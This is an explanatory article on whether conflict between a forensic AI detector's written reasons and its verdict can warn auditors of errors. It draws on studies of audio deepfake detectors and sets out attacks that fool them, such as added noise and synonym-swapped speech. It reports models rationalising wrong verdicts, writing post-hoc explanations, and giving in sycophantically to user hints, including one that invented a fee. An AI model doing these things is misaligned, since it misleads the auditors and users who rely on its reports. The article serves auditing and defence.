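# Internal conflict and uncertainty as warning signals for auditors of forensic AI

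## AI verdicts on evidence and the idea of an internal alarm

Forensic AI is software that uses machine learning to answer questions about evidence, such as whether two photographs show the same face, whether a person or a program wrote a text, or whether a recorded voice is human or synthetic. Its verdict is usually a label such as "real" or "fake", often with a number beside it. Police, courts and companies that rely on these verdicts need someone to check them, but an auditor can rarely redo each case by hand. Researchers have therefore begun to look for a signal inside the model that rises when a verdict is wrong.

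In a hypothetical case, a former employee sues over a dismissal and offers a recording in which a manager appears to admit that the official reason for the firing was false. The company replies that the voice is a deepfake, an imitation made with AI. An examiner runs the file through a detector, which labels it "real" with 97% confidence, and an auditor must decide whether the examiner can rely on that result. The case resembles a hypothetical in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), which also reports a shortage of forensic analysts to verify such material.

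Neither the company's denial nor careful listening settles the matter. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes an Iowa ruling that admitted a video because the defendant had nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated it. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people in an online listening game. The players were right 68.7% of the time overall and only 64.1% of the time on genuine clips, while a detector running alongside them was right 94.5% of the time. An auditor who overrules such a tool by ear will usually be wrong, which makes the tool's mistakes hard to catch.

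Accepting fake evidence and rejecting genuine evidence both do harm. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises guidance to judges that distinguishes the risk that one party might pass off a fabrication as genuine from the risk that another might dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

### What a detector does and who checks it

Synthetic speech carries traces of the software that made it. *Don't Guess, Escalate* (Boato, Montibeller and colleagues, 2025) mentions the fingerprints of vocoders (the components that produce the final waveform) and irregularities in the strength of different frequencies. To detect such traces, a neural network is trained on many correctly labelled recordings, adjusting its internal numbers until its scores separate real speech from fake. In use, it scores a new file and compares the result with a threshold. The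 97% in the dismissal case comes from such a score. Boato and colleagues point out that forensic tools rarely calibrate their confidence figures, so the auditor cannot assume that the detector is right in 97 of every 100 cases where it reports 97%.

A newer kind of detector, the audio language model, takes sound and a written question as input and answers in prose. It can list features of the voice, such as flat intonation or missing breaths, before giving a verdict.

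Examiners who use these tools do some of the checking themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing a programme, described in its *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, that would train examiners to validate software on material like their own casework. The test material should include low-bitrate surveillance footage and files compressed by social media platforms. Examiners should also test detectors on fakes from generators newer than those in the training data, and repeat the tests after each software update. Private benchmarks test detectors for buyers. For example, Podonos, a company that evaluates speech technology, ranks audio detectors on a common set of clips.

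Such tests give an error rate over many files, but the auditor has only one. As Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) point out in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, an auditor who knows that a detector has a 5% error rate still does not know which 5% of its verdicts are wrong.

### How a verdict goes wrong

A detector makes some ordinary errors even on the kind of recording it was trained on, because genuine and synthetic speech overlap in whatever the network measures. Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* reports that Resemble AI's system, one of the best on the Podonos test, labeled 2.5% of genuine clips fake and 1.4% of fakes genuine.

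Other errors come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Many audio detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, a public collection whose fakes come from speech systems of 2018 and earlier. In *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, all six dedicated audio detectors separated real from fake almost perfectly on that collection. On current voices, nine of the 11 downloadable systems in the Podonos test scored between 47.63% and 62.89%, where guessing would give 50%, and one of them labelled every clip fake, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). Neural Defend sells a competing product, but its explanation, outdated training data, is plausible. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* also reports that an open model now meets the company's standard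 for production use, so free availability did not cause the low scores.

More training data may not fix this. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won’t Generalize* (2025) argues that speech conditions are unbounded and keep changing, so a few more datasets cannot cover them. The dismissal recording could fall outside the training data both because a messaging app compressed it and because the voice, if cloned, came from a generator released last month.

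In the third kind of failure, somebody alters the input to deceive the detector. Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026) tested two such attacks in *SARA*. An acoustic attack adds hiss, wind or coughing, stretches the timing or shifts the pitch. In a linguistic attack, a program swaps words for synonyms to find a version that keeps the meaning but makes the classifier fail, and a synthesiser then speaks the new text. In their example, changing "She spoke clearly" to "She spoke flawlessly" gives the same synthetic voice a different rhythm.

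An attacker may have added a cough to a recording, or someone nearby may have coughed, so the auditor often cannot tell an attack from an accident. But a benchmark error rate is less informative when there is an attacker, because it was measured on recordings that nobody chose for their effect on the detector. A forger with access to the detector can generate fifty versions of a recording and submit the one that passes.

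### A signal from the model itself

The auditor sees the same word, "real", whichever failure has occurred. The idea of an internal alarm starts from the fact that this word is the last step of a long computation and omits almost everything before it. Earlier steps may have detected traces of the forgery without changing the final decision. For example, an audio language model might write that the speaker never draws breath and that the intonation is flat, which is evidence of a forgery, and still wrongly conclude that the recording is genuine.

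In January 2026, Nguyen and Le's team proposed that conflict between a model's reasons and its verdict could serve as a "silent alarm" for human auditors. Here, a "fooled" model is one that gives a wrong output on a misleading input. "Doubt" and "conflict" refer to measurable patterns in outputs or internal numbers, without implying that the model feels anything. The alarm fails if an attack distorts the reasons along with the verdict, because no conflict remains to detect. The team saw this problem in its own experiments.

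An auditor can look for the signal in three places: the model's written reasons, its confidence, and its activations. Written reasons are the easiest to read, but only models that produce text have them. Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own verdict. An auditor can also check how much it varies across repeated runs or across several detectors judging the same file. Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its verdict. A monitor, which is a separate measurement of those numbers, can score how unusual a recording's activations are, but this requires access to the model's internals. In the dismissal case, an auditor of a commercial tool that returns just "real, 97%" can examine only its confidence.

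An alarm does not establish that the recording is fake. It sends the verdict to a human, who still has to find out.

### Measuring an alarm

Suppose an examiner runs 1,000 recordings through a detector, and later investigation shows that 50 of the verdicts were wrong. The base rate, which is how common wrong verdicts are before anyone looks at the alarm, is 5%. The alarm fires on 40 of the 50 wrong verdicts and on 95 of the 950 correct ones. Its false alarm rate, the share of correct verdicts on which it fires, is 95 out of 950, or 10%.

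When most verdicts are right, an alarm with a 10% false alarm rate can still be wrong most of the times it fires. If 50 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and the alarm fires on 40 of those and on 95 of the 950 right ones, the reviewer opens 135 files and finds 40 errors, so about 30% of alarms are justified. If the detector improves until only 10 verdicts in 1,000 are wrong, the same alarm fires on 8 of those and on 99 of the 990 right ones. The share of justified alarms falls to about 7% because the base rate of errors is lower.

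The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is under one hypothesis than under the other, and it determines how much the finding should shift an opinion. In the first example, the alarm fires on 80% of wrong verdicts and 10% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying the odds before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds of a wrong verdict therefore rise from 1 to 19 to 8 to 19, which is again a probability of about 30%. The alarm stays quiet on 20% of wrong verdicts and 90% of right ones, a ratio of roughly 0.22, so a quiet alarm lowers the chance of error from 5% to a little over 1%.

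Forensic scientists already use likelihood ratios for glass fragments, voices and faces, and *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) combines them with neural networks. In these uses, the hypotheses concern the evidence itself, such as whether a recording is genuine or fake. At its benchmark rates, Resemble AI's detector labels 97.5% of genuine recordings and 1.4% of fake ones "real", so a "real" verdict is about 70 times as likely for a genuine recording as for a fake one.

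This figure can't be calculated from accuracy alone. Biometric Update also lists Reality Defender's detector, which was 71.3% accurate but called 53.7% of genuine clips fake. Since half the clips in the test were fake, it must have missed about 4% of the fakes. A "fake" verdict therefore multiplies the odds that a clip is forged by less than 2, while a "real" verdict multiplies the odds that it is genuine by about 12.

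These factors hold only for recordings like those in the benchmark. If a forger's method gets half of all fakes past Resemble AI's detector, the factor of 70 drops to about 2, but the printed verdict looks the same. The base rate is also uncertain. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way* (2026) notes that US courts have seen few reported cases of deepfake evidence, so an auditor has little data for estimating that rate.

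Many alarms produce a score instead of a yes or no, and a score has no false alarm rate until someone picks a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks cases without a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose an alarm gives three wrong verdicts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four right ones scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong verdict scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that positive cases tend to score lower than negative ones. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh, one detector of AI-written text had an AUROC of 0.292 and flagged 81.4% of the human passages.

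### Beyond audio

Direct evidence for the alarm comes mostly from audio, and from a narrow part of it. Nguyen and colleagues tested five open audio language models on English speech from ASVspoof 2019. The focus on audio has a practical reason. *Watching the Wrong Thing* (Gavin_Lee, 2026), an audit of two audio detectors, investigated whether someone looking inside a model can tell when it is being fooled. Audio suited this question because the models are small and open. According to the paper, AASIST, one of the standard detectors, has only about 298,000 parameters, and one person can examine all of it.

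In face matching, the usual safeguard is still a human check outside the model. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) reports that some officers have treated an unverified match as definitive. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that the success of human review depends on the algorithm and its security configuration. For text, *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) studies detectors that adjust their confidence to the length of a passage and can return no verdict.

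Work on images and video comes closer to an internal alarm. Gardoș (2026), in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a set of 4,000 political images, half of them synthetic, and judged uncertainty scores by whether they were higher for misclassified images. Sharma, Ghasemigol and Motai (2026), in *Architecture-Adaptive Uncertainty Fusion for Deepfake Detection*, combined five such scores for face-video detectors. Their stated aim was to predict which verdicts are wrong and queue those for human review. This is effectively an auditor's alarm based on confidence and activations.

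Researchers also study activations outside forensics. *CLOSE* (2026) examines models that describe photographs and sometimes mention objects that are not there. It looks for those errors in the models' hidden states, including cases where the model, when asked, says the object is present.

Comparing a model's reasons with its verdict has spread least. *ForgeryVCR* (2026), on image forgery, uses a second AI model to judge whether the first one's reasoning agrees with its final prediction, but only to count faulty explanations for research, not to help auditors. *Evidence-Grounded Forensic Reasoning for Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation* (2026) mentions an image detector, DF-LLaVA, in which conflict prompts the model to reconsider its answer. Even in audio research, *SEAR* (2026) grades a model's verdict and its written rationale each against a reference answer. An auditor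 with a single disputed recording has no reference answer and can only compare the rationale with the verdict.

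## Comparing a model's written reasons with its verdict

Anyone who reads a model's reasons can see whether they support its verdict. A conflict between the two is useful to an auditor only if it accompanies wrong verdicts more often than right ones. The main evidence on this comes from *SARA* (posted in January 2026 and revised in May), the study in which Nguyen, Fleming and Le proposed the silent alarm.

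### How the study measures conflict

Nguyen and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-multimodal, Gemma 3n, Granite 3.3 and Audio Flamingo 3. They first fine-tuned each model, meaning that they trained it further, on ASVspoof 2019 recordings paired with written analyses. The model learned to comment on six aspects of the speech before giving its verdict:

- prosody (pitch, tone and rhythm)
- disfluency (pauses and fillers such as "um")
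- speed
- speaking style (accent and articulation)
- liveliness (breathing and other signs of a living speaker)
- quality (background noise and microphone artefacts)

The team fine-tuned a second language model, Qwen3-8B, as a judge that reads what a model wrote about one aspect and labels the passage as pointing to "real" or "fake". The judge receives only the text, so it cannot check whether a reason is true. If a model writes that the pitch hardly varies, as in synthetic speech, the judge labels the reason "fake" even if the pitch in the recording varies a great deal.

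Two scores follow from these labels. For one aspect and N recordings, let *v* be the model's verdict on a recording, *t* the true label, and *r* the judge's label for the written reason. Coherence is the share of all recordings in which the reason and the verdict agree:

Coherence = (number of recordings with *r* = *v*) ÷ N

Dissonance covers only the mistakes:

Dissonance = (number of recordings with *v* ≠ *t* and *r* ≠ *v*) ÷ (number of recordings with *v* ≠ *t*)

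The overall figure is the average over the six aspects. Because there are only two labels, a reason that contradicts a wrong verdict must support the correct label.

Suppose the dismissal recording is fake and the model classifies it as real. Its trace lists flat pitch and no audible breathing, which the judge labels "fake", and natural pauses, normal pace, a consistent accent and ordinary room noise, which the judge labels "real". Four of the six reasons match the verdict, so the trace's coherence is 4/6, or 67%. Because the verdict is wrong, the trace also counts towards dissonance, with a value of 2/6, or 33%. If the recording were genuine, the same six reasons would still give a coherence of 67%, but the trace would not count towards dissonance.

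The auditor reads the same text in both situations and does not know which one applies. Nobody can calculate dissonance for a live case, because the calculation requires the true label. Dissonance is a hit rate measured in testing, the share of wrong verdicts that would set off an alarm based on conflict. The auditor also needs the false alarm rate, which neither formula gives directly.

### What happened when the recordings changed

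The team made three kinds of changes to the sound: background noise, timing, and loudness with echo. When it changed the words, it used a synthesiser to speak each new text in four voices, American and British, male and female.

Changing the sound cut coherence by an average of 14.2 points across the five models, and changing the words cut it by an average of 3.9 points. The table gives the January figures for four of the models, as percentages before and after the change. The sound columns average the three groups of alterations, and the word columns average the four voices.

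| Model | Coherence, sound changed | Coherence, words changed | Dissonance, sound changed | Dissonance, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 86.2 → 78.0 | 87.9 → 80.6 | 46.0 → 29.2 | 2.8 → 9.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 88.6 → 75.5 | 89.5 → 69.0 | 16.7 → 36.1 | 34.4 → 33.4 |
| Gemma 3n | 70.6 → 43.2 | 64.0 → 86.9 | 83.4 → 67.9 | 12.6 → 11.2 |
| Granite 3.3 | 88.0 → 73.4 | 85.4 → 67.0 | 17.2 → 27.8 | 22.1 → 9.9 |

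When the sound was altered, Phi-4's dissonance rose by 19.4 points, as it should if dissonance is to work as a warning signal. More than a third of the reasons it gave for wrong verdicts then contradicted those verdicts. Dissonance also rose in Granite and Audio Flamingo 3, but it fell by 16.8 points in Qwen2-Audio and by 15.5 in Gemma, so the mean shift across the five models is close to zero. The effect also depended on the type of alteration. Granite's dissonance rose by 18.9 points after changes to loudness and echo, but by only 0.1 after changes to timing. An auditor therefore cannot assume that tampering with the sound makes a warning more likely.

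The average effect of word changes is small, but the effects on individual models vary even more widely, from a loss of 20.5 points of coherence in Phi-4 to a gain of 22.9 in Gemma. Gemma's worst result came with the American female voice. The attack succeeded on every clip, and 95.3% of Gemma's reasons supported the wrong verdict. When all the verdicts are wrong, coherence and dissonance must add up to 100%, so only 4.7% of the reasons could have warned anyone. Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern rationalisation and describe the collapse of coherence under sound changes as panic.

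The figures from before the attacks matter as much as the changes. On unaltered recordings, Gemma's dissonance was 83.4% in the sound test and 12.6% in the word test, and Qwen2-Audio's was 46.0% and 2.8%. The two tests used the same models but different recordings. A hit rate measured on one collection of speech is therefore a poor guide to the hit rate on another, and an auditor who deals with phone messages would need to measure it on phone messages.

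Some of these figures also rest on few mistakes. Qwen2-Audio was right on 97.1% of the unaltered recordings in the sound test, so its 46.0% describes the remaining 2.9%. Between 34% and 54% of the attacks on it succeeded, depending on the type, so the 29.2% measured after the alterations covers a much larger set of errors. The fall from 46.0% to 29.2% therefore compares two different sets of mistakes and does not show that conflict disappeared from particular recordings.

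The published scores also allow a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. After changes to loudness and echo, 62.4% of Gemma's reasons contradicted its verdict (a coherence of 37.6%). The attacks succeeded 48.1% of the time, and 78.2% of the reasons behind wrong verdicts contradicted them. If the success rate stands in for the share of wrong verdicts, those verdicts account for about 38 of the 62 percentage points. The other 25 or so must come from right verdicts, so nearly half (48%) of the reasons behind Gemma's right verdicts contradicted them too. The likelihood ratio for one contradicting reason is therefore 78 to 48, or about 1.6. The same calculation for Phi-4 with added noise gives 41% against 17%, a ratio of about 2.4.

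Ratios this low would barely change an auditor's opinion. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, a ratio of 2.4 raises the chance of an error to about 11%. But the estimate is crude. The success rate may not be a reliable stand-in, because the published figures for Granite on the American male voice cannot all be true of the same set of recordings under these formulas. Several contradicting reasons in one trace could also be stronger evidence than one.

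### Whether the reasons record what the model heard

Conflict between a model's written reasons and its verdict would be easiest to trust if the reasons recorded what the model detected in the sound. A note about missing breaths would then be evidence whatever the verdict. The January version of *SARA* relied on this idea. It argued that elevated dissonance meant the reasoning reflected an anomaly that the final label did not, and that writing out reasons protects models that perceive audio well.

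Asking for reasons protected some models when the team attacked them by changing the words. The attacks' success rate fell from 82.8% to 31.5% on Qwen2-Audio and from 94.3% to 51.8% on Granite, but it rose from 31.1% to 52.6% on Phi-4 and from 54.9% to 82.8% on Gemma. The January explanation was that Qwen2-Audio and Granite perceive sound better, with perception scores above 80% on some aspects.

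The January results for sound changes fit this explanation poorly, because better hearing should have helped most where the sound itself had changed. The study paired four models with three groups of sound changes. In ten of the twelve pairings, attacks succeeded more often when the model wrote reasons than when it gave only a verdict. Qwen2-Audio did worse with reasons in all three of its pairings.

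The perception scores also depended on the test used. In January the team asked yes-or-no questions about 100 clips, which it had selected according to whether attacks on Qwen2-Audio had succeeded. It took the majority vote of three commercial AI models as the correct answer. For the May version it built a test of 2,621 clips from two collections with expert annotations, MMSU and MMAU-Pro, and sorted the questions under the same six aspects. The best model's mean perception score on that test was 49.4%.

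The two scores are not directly comparable because guessing gives 50% on yes-or-no questions, while many of the newer questions, such as identifying an accent or an emotion, can have more than two possible answers. A score of 49.4% may therefore be better than chance, but it is still too low for an auditor to treat the written reasons as observations. If the best of five models gets about half of such questions wrong, its comment that a speaker never breathes needs checking before anyone relies on it. The May figure removes most of the support for the claim that the reasons record what the model heard. Conflict may still accompany errors even if the reasons are unreliable, but only the hit rates and false alarm rates can support that weaker claim.

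Research on other models supports this caution. *SEAR* gave six audio language models clips from ASVspoof 2019 and 2021 and asked them to pick the acoustic feature that most strongly indicated a fake. Qwen2-Audio was right about 24% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The models did no better when they had to choose the measured value of a given feature. Yet their written rationales all scored between 83% and 85% on textual similarity to reference explanations. *SEAR* tested the models without fine-tuning them for the task, so the versions in *SARA* may detect more. The result still shows that a model can write a convincing forensic explanation without being able to identify the evidence it describes.

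Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, asked Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni general questions about audio clips, then replaced the clips with silence and asked again. Another language model rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how closely the new reasoning matched the old. On one benchmark, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 3.65 with no sound because it often described things that were not there. Qwen2.5-Omni more often reported that it could hear nothing.

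The same team added a spoken wrong answer to the clips. On questions about animal sounds, this cut Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from about 75% to about 25%. The models appear to give spoken words more weight than other sounds, which may help explain why changing only the words of a recording could deceive the detectors in *SARA*. But none of these questions concerned deepfakes.

#### What the models learned to write

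The training material is another reason for doubt, because the models learned to write analyses from synthetic examples. For the January version, GPT-5 wrote several thousand of these examples. The team fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on them, had it write three new analyses of every training recording, kept the most consistent one, and repeated the cycle three times. This produced 25,108 analyses, about 90% of them about fakes. The May version instead used initial analyses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with 100 examples the team annotated themselves.

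In two of the examples that the team printed, the same features of speech support opposite verdicts. In an analysis of a fake, speech without fillers or pauses is "a significant red flag", while in an analysis of a genuine recording, speech without hesitations, pauses or fillers is typical of a calm person. Unvarying pitch is likewise a sign of a synthesiser in one and of a neutral mood in the other. A model trained on such examples can learn to interpret the same observation in whichever way suits the verdict. Its reasons would then agree with its verdict whether or not the verdict was right.

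The January version acknowledged a further bias. Qwen2-Audio had rewritten the examples, so they matched its style, and the other models might write less consistently as a result. Some of the difference in coherence between Qwen2-Audio and Gemma could therefore come from the training material rather than from how well each model processes audio.

Models can also argue for either verdict on request. *ICLAD* (2026) describes a detection method that prompts an audio language model to write evidence that a clip is real and evidence that the same clip is fake, without telling it which is correct. Some of this evidence cites features that do not exist in the audio or cues that do not indicate the true label, so the method later shows the model that label and has it discard them. An auditor with a disputed recording does not have the true label and cannot filter the model's reasons this way.

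Human explanations are not a consistent standard for judging a model's reasons either. In *Towards Robust Speech Deepfake Detection via Human-Inspired Reasoning*, Dvirniak, Kushnir and colleagues (2026) collected judgments and reasons for more than 41,000 audio clips from 37 trained, paid annotators. Annotators who marked a clip as artificial chose from a list of 14 reasons, such as unnatural pauses or unusual intonation. Their agreement on individual reasons ranged from 0.05 to 0.56 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their complete sets of reasons overlapped more, with an average similarity of 0.78 out of 1. Even people who can recognise a fake often disagree about a particular cue, so a single questionable sentence in a model's analysis is a poor basis for rejecting its verdict.

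### Whether the verdict follows from the reasons

The other half of the comparison is the link between the reasons and the verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. An explanation can instead be post hoc, meaning the model had in effect settled on the answer before writing the reasons.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced tests for this in text-only models. The researchers cut the written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If it did not, the reasoning had probably not affected the answer. Smaller models often reasoned more faithfully than larger, more capable ones, so the results from *SARA*, whose models are mid-sized, may not carry over to bigger detectors.

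Mousavi and colleagues applied the same tests to their two audio models. The more of the reasoning they cut, corrupted or replaced with dummy text, the more often the answers changed. When they only paraphrased the reasoning, the answers hardly changed, which suggests that the models were using its meaning and not some hidden pattern in the wording. The answers therefore depended on reasoning that was only loosely tied to the audio. Dvirniak and colleagues likewise found that their detector's final decisions depended strongly on the preceding text, which often described deepfakes from newer generators as genuine speech.

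This combination is bad for an alarm based on conflict, because a model that mishears the recording and then reasons consistently from what it misheard reaches a wrong verdict with matching reasons. *SEAR* reports an experiment that created this situation on purpose by giving a model acoustic measurements from a different recording. Compared with correct measurements, the wrong ones raised the model's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes as often as it flags genuine clips) by 30 points on ASVspoof 2019 and by 18 points on ASVspoof 2021.

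Other models follow their reasons less closely. In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) built an audio language model that states which stretch of a recording is synthetic, if any, before it decides. They point out that such a model can still decide from the audio and write an explanation to match. To test this, they reversed the statement and let the model decide again. With ordinary training, the decision followed the reversed statement in 73.8% of cases. In the rest, the model kept its verdict even though its stated evidence no longer supported it.

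They then changed the training by reversing the statement in a fifth of the examples that contained explanations and teaching the model to decide accordingly. After that, 99.5% of decisions followed the edited evidence, even in wording the model had never seen. This makes the explanation a more faithful account of the decision, but auditors will find almost no conflict between the two, because the verdict now follows whatever the model states, right or wrong.

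An alarm based on conflict between a model's reasons and its verdict therefore depends on the model being imperfect. The reasons must respond to the recording, or the conflict is noise, and the verdict must sometimes depart from the reasons for any conflict to occur. If the reasons reflected the recording more accurately, a contradiction would be more informative. If the verdict followed the reasons more closely, contradictions would be rarer, and the remaining errors would come with supporting reasons. A vendor that trains its detector to explain itself consistently could weaken the alarm without meaning to.

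Xiao and Dang's model gives some reasons that an auditor can check against the recording without relying on the model. It makes statements in fixed categories, such as the level of the speech and how far it stands out from the noise. Ordinary software can measure both, and the model's statements about them were correct for 88% to 100% of recordings. But these measurements describe the recording conditions and do not show whether the voice is synthetic. An auditor can check the most important statement, which part of the recording is synthetic, only against labels, and a disputed recording has none.

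Their results also suggest comparing the model's immediate answer with the one it gives after writing its reasons. On a set of recordings of genuine speech with parts replaced by synthetic speech, the model caught 78.4% of the fakes when asked for an immediate answer and 99.6% when it first wrote its reasons. An auditor could ask for both answers and send the recording to an examiner if they differ. The two answers can differ even when the model's reasons always agree with its final verdict. The value of this check would depend on how often the answers also differ on genuine recordings, which the figures for fakes do not show.

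### Errors by the judge

Every coherence and dissonance score in *SARA* depends on the Qwen3-8B judge, so the judge's mistakes can look like conflict in the model. Nguyen and colleagues checked the judge on 100 traces they had labelled themselves, and it reached an F1 score of 95.2%. F1 combines the share of a judge's labels that are correct with the share of relevant cases it finds.

An F1 score is not exactly an accuracy rate, but a judge that mislabels 5% of reasons in either direction is a fair illustration. Such a judge would report 5% conflict for a model whose reasons always support its verdicts. In general:

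Measured conflict = 5% + 0.9 × true conflict

A constant error of this size cannot explain the 14.2-point fall in coherence, because it would make a real fall of 15.8 points look like 14.2. But it does matter for low scores such as Gemma's 4.7% dissonance on the American female voice, which could consist entirely of judge errors. In that case, the model's reasons contained no warning.

The chance of error also grows when the auditor looks at a whole trace. If the judge labels six aspects and gets each one wrong 5% of the time, independently, there is a 26% chance of at least one wrong label. An auditor who sends every trace with a labeled contradiction to review would send about a quarter of the consistent ones. Requiring two labeled contradictions would reduce this to about 3%, but the auditor would miss traces with one real contradiction.

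The sample of 100 traces is also small. If the judge made five mistakes in 100, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The error rate may also vary. If altered recordings lead a model to write more muddled text, and the judge misreads muddled text more often, measured coherence will fall even if the model's reasoning is no more contradictory than before. Because the authors both designed the categories and labelled the traces, a check with outside annotators on altered and unaltered recordings would be more convincing.

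*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) shows how much an audit can depend on the judge. One language model audited the written reasoning of others on mathematical and causal questions. Like someone auditing a disputed recording, the auditor did not know the correct answers and checked only whether the steps supported the conclusion. This worked well where the steps were simple. In one arithmetic problem, a user suggested that the answer was 50. Llama 3.3 correctly worked out 45, but answered 50 to agree with the user. It corrected itself after the auditor pointed out the contradiction. Across 500 such problems, firm feedback of this kind raised Llama's accuracy from 90.2% to 96.6%.

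The auditor itself was often wrong on causal questions. It had to name the type of error in an argument, such as confounding, where a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. It was right 86.1% of the time when it diagnosed confounding, but only 14.5% of the time when it diagnosed a feedback loop. Chang and Geng also report a "dissonance rate" of 48% to 55%, by which they mean the share of detected errors that a model fails to correct after feedback. They attribute part of this rate to the auditor's wrong diagnoses, which misled the models.

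Changing the judge also changed the conclusions. Chang and Geng sorted five models into categories by how they responded to criticism, first with GPT-4o as the judge and then with the stronger GPT-5.2. Three of the five models changed category, although the responses were identical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from "discerning" to "sycophantic", meaning that it gave in to criticism whether or not the criticism was valid. The exact rates do not transfer to *SARA*, because the study used older models and text problems rather than audio. Anyone who relies on coherence scores should still have a second judge label the same traces and check whether the ranking of the models stays the same.

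The study also warns against asking the model to think again, a natural response to conflict. In 5,996 trials on the arithmetic problems, feedback turned 95 wrong answers into right ones and 120 right answers into wrong ones. Politely worded feedback preceded 88 of those 120 losses. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had calculated the correct cost of a house, but after a gentle hint it invented a setup fee to reach the wrong figure the hint suggested. An auditor who questions a detector about its verdict should therefore keep the original trace, because the second answer may depend more on the question than on the recording.

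Even an accurate judge can miss errors when it checks only whether a model's reasoning contradicts its conclusion. Chang and Geng found 51 causal problems that every model continued to get wrong under every form of feedback. The reasoning was orderly and supported the conclusion, but both were wrong.

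## Telling a misled model from a panicking one

An auditor should fear a misled model most, because it gives an orderly argument for a wrong verdict and looks the same from outside as a model that is right. A panicking model is one whose reasons stop supporting its verdicts under strain, and that conflict can reveal the problem to an auditor. "Panic" here describes a pattern in the text, not the panic-like representations that other work studies in language models' activations.

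### The claim of January 2026

The January version of *SARA* linked each state to a kind of tampering. According to Nguyen and colleagues, changing the sound of a recording makes a model panic, so coherence falls and dissonance is high. Changing the words makes it rationalise, so it writes a plausible case for the wrong label while coherence stays high and dissonance stays low. On this view, high dissonance distinguishes a panicking model from a rationalising one and serves as the silent alarm.

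Two statistics supported the claim. The team had 28 combinations of model and alteration, 12 for sound and 16 for words. Dissonance averaged 40.3% after the sound changes and 16.0% after the word changes. A Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming the groups are equally spread out, gave t = -4.04 (p < .001), so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Dissonance also tended to fall as coherence rose across the 28 combinations, with a correlation of r = -0.79.

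The clearest case of a misled model is Gemma on the reworded clips in the American female voice, where every verdict was wrong despite 95.3% coherence and only 4.7% dissonance. That case is enough to show that a model can be wrong with almost no visible conflict. The broader claim that dissonance separates panic from rationalisation is much weaker.

### Problems with the evidence for the claim

The gap between the two averages existed before anyone altered the recordings. Dissonance on the unaltered recordings averaged 40.8% in the sound test and 18.0% in the word test, almost the same as the 40.3% and 16.0% measured after the alterations. The two tests used different recordings, and the gap came from something about those recordings or how the models handled them. The t-test therefore shows that the two test sets differ, not that tampering with sound raises dissonance or that tampering with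 words lowers it.

Gemma's reasons contradicted its mistakes slightly less often under attack than in ordinary use. Its dissonance was 85.8% on the original recordings and 78.2% on the same recordings after changes to loudness and echo. The second figure is the highest for any altered set, and could be mistaken for a strong warning if read without the first.

Qwen2-Audio runs against the claim altogether. Its dissonance fell when the sound changed and rose when the words changed.

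The correlation of -0.79 has a different weakness. The arithmetic partly guarantees it, because both measures come from the same judgement about whether a reason agrees with the verdict. If half of a model's verdicts are wrong, every 10-point rise in dissonance lowers coherence by 5 points unless the reasons behind right verdicts change too.

Gemma also accounts for most of the correlation between coherence and dissonance. Without its seven combinations, the correlation weakens from -0.79 to about -0.17 across the remaining 21, so coherence is a weak predictor of dissonance for the other three models.

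Even a sound version of the claim would be hard to use, because nobody can compute dissonance for a live case. The auditor sees whether there is conflict, and has to estimate how likely that result would be if the verdict were wrong and if it were right.

### Panic and poor recordings

Most of the sound "attacks" in *SARA* are changes that also occur in ordinary recordings. Nguyen and colleagues added hiss, rain, footsteps or coughing, with the background between 5 and 25 decibels quieter than the speech. They stretched or squeezed the timing by up to 10%, shifted clips by up to two seconds, halved or doubled the volume, faded clips in and out, and added an echo. They did not use the model's answers to find its weak points for any of these changes. A phone on a table in an echoing meeting room could produce several of these changes at once.

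If such changes make a model panic, its panic may mean only that the recording is poor. The manager's admission could be genuine but badly recorded, and the detector's reasons could still contradict its verdict.

Dedicated detectors, which don't give reasons for their verdicts, also struggle with ordinary handling of recordings. Li, Chen and Wei tested ten detectors against 16 kinds of corruption in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2025). Most coped fairly well with noise but did badly when the audio was modified or compressed, especially by neural codecs, which use a neural network to shrink a sound file. Compression is often harder to hear than noise, so an auditor can't rely on listening to decide whether a recording is poor enough to explain the conflict.

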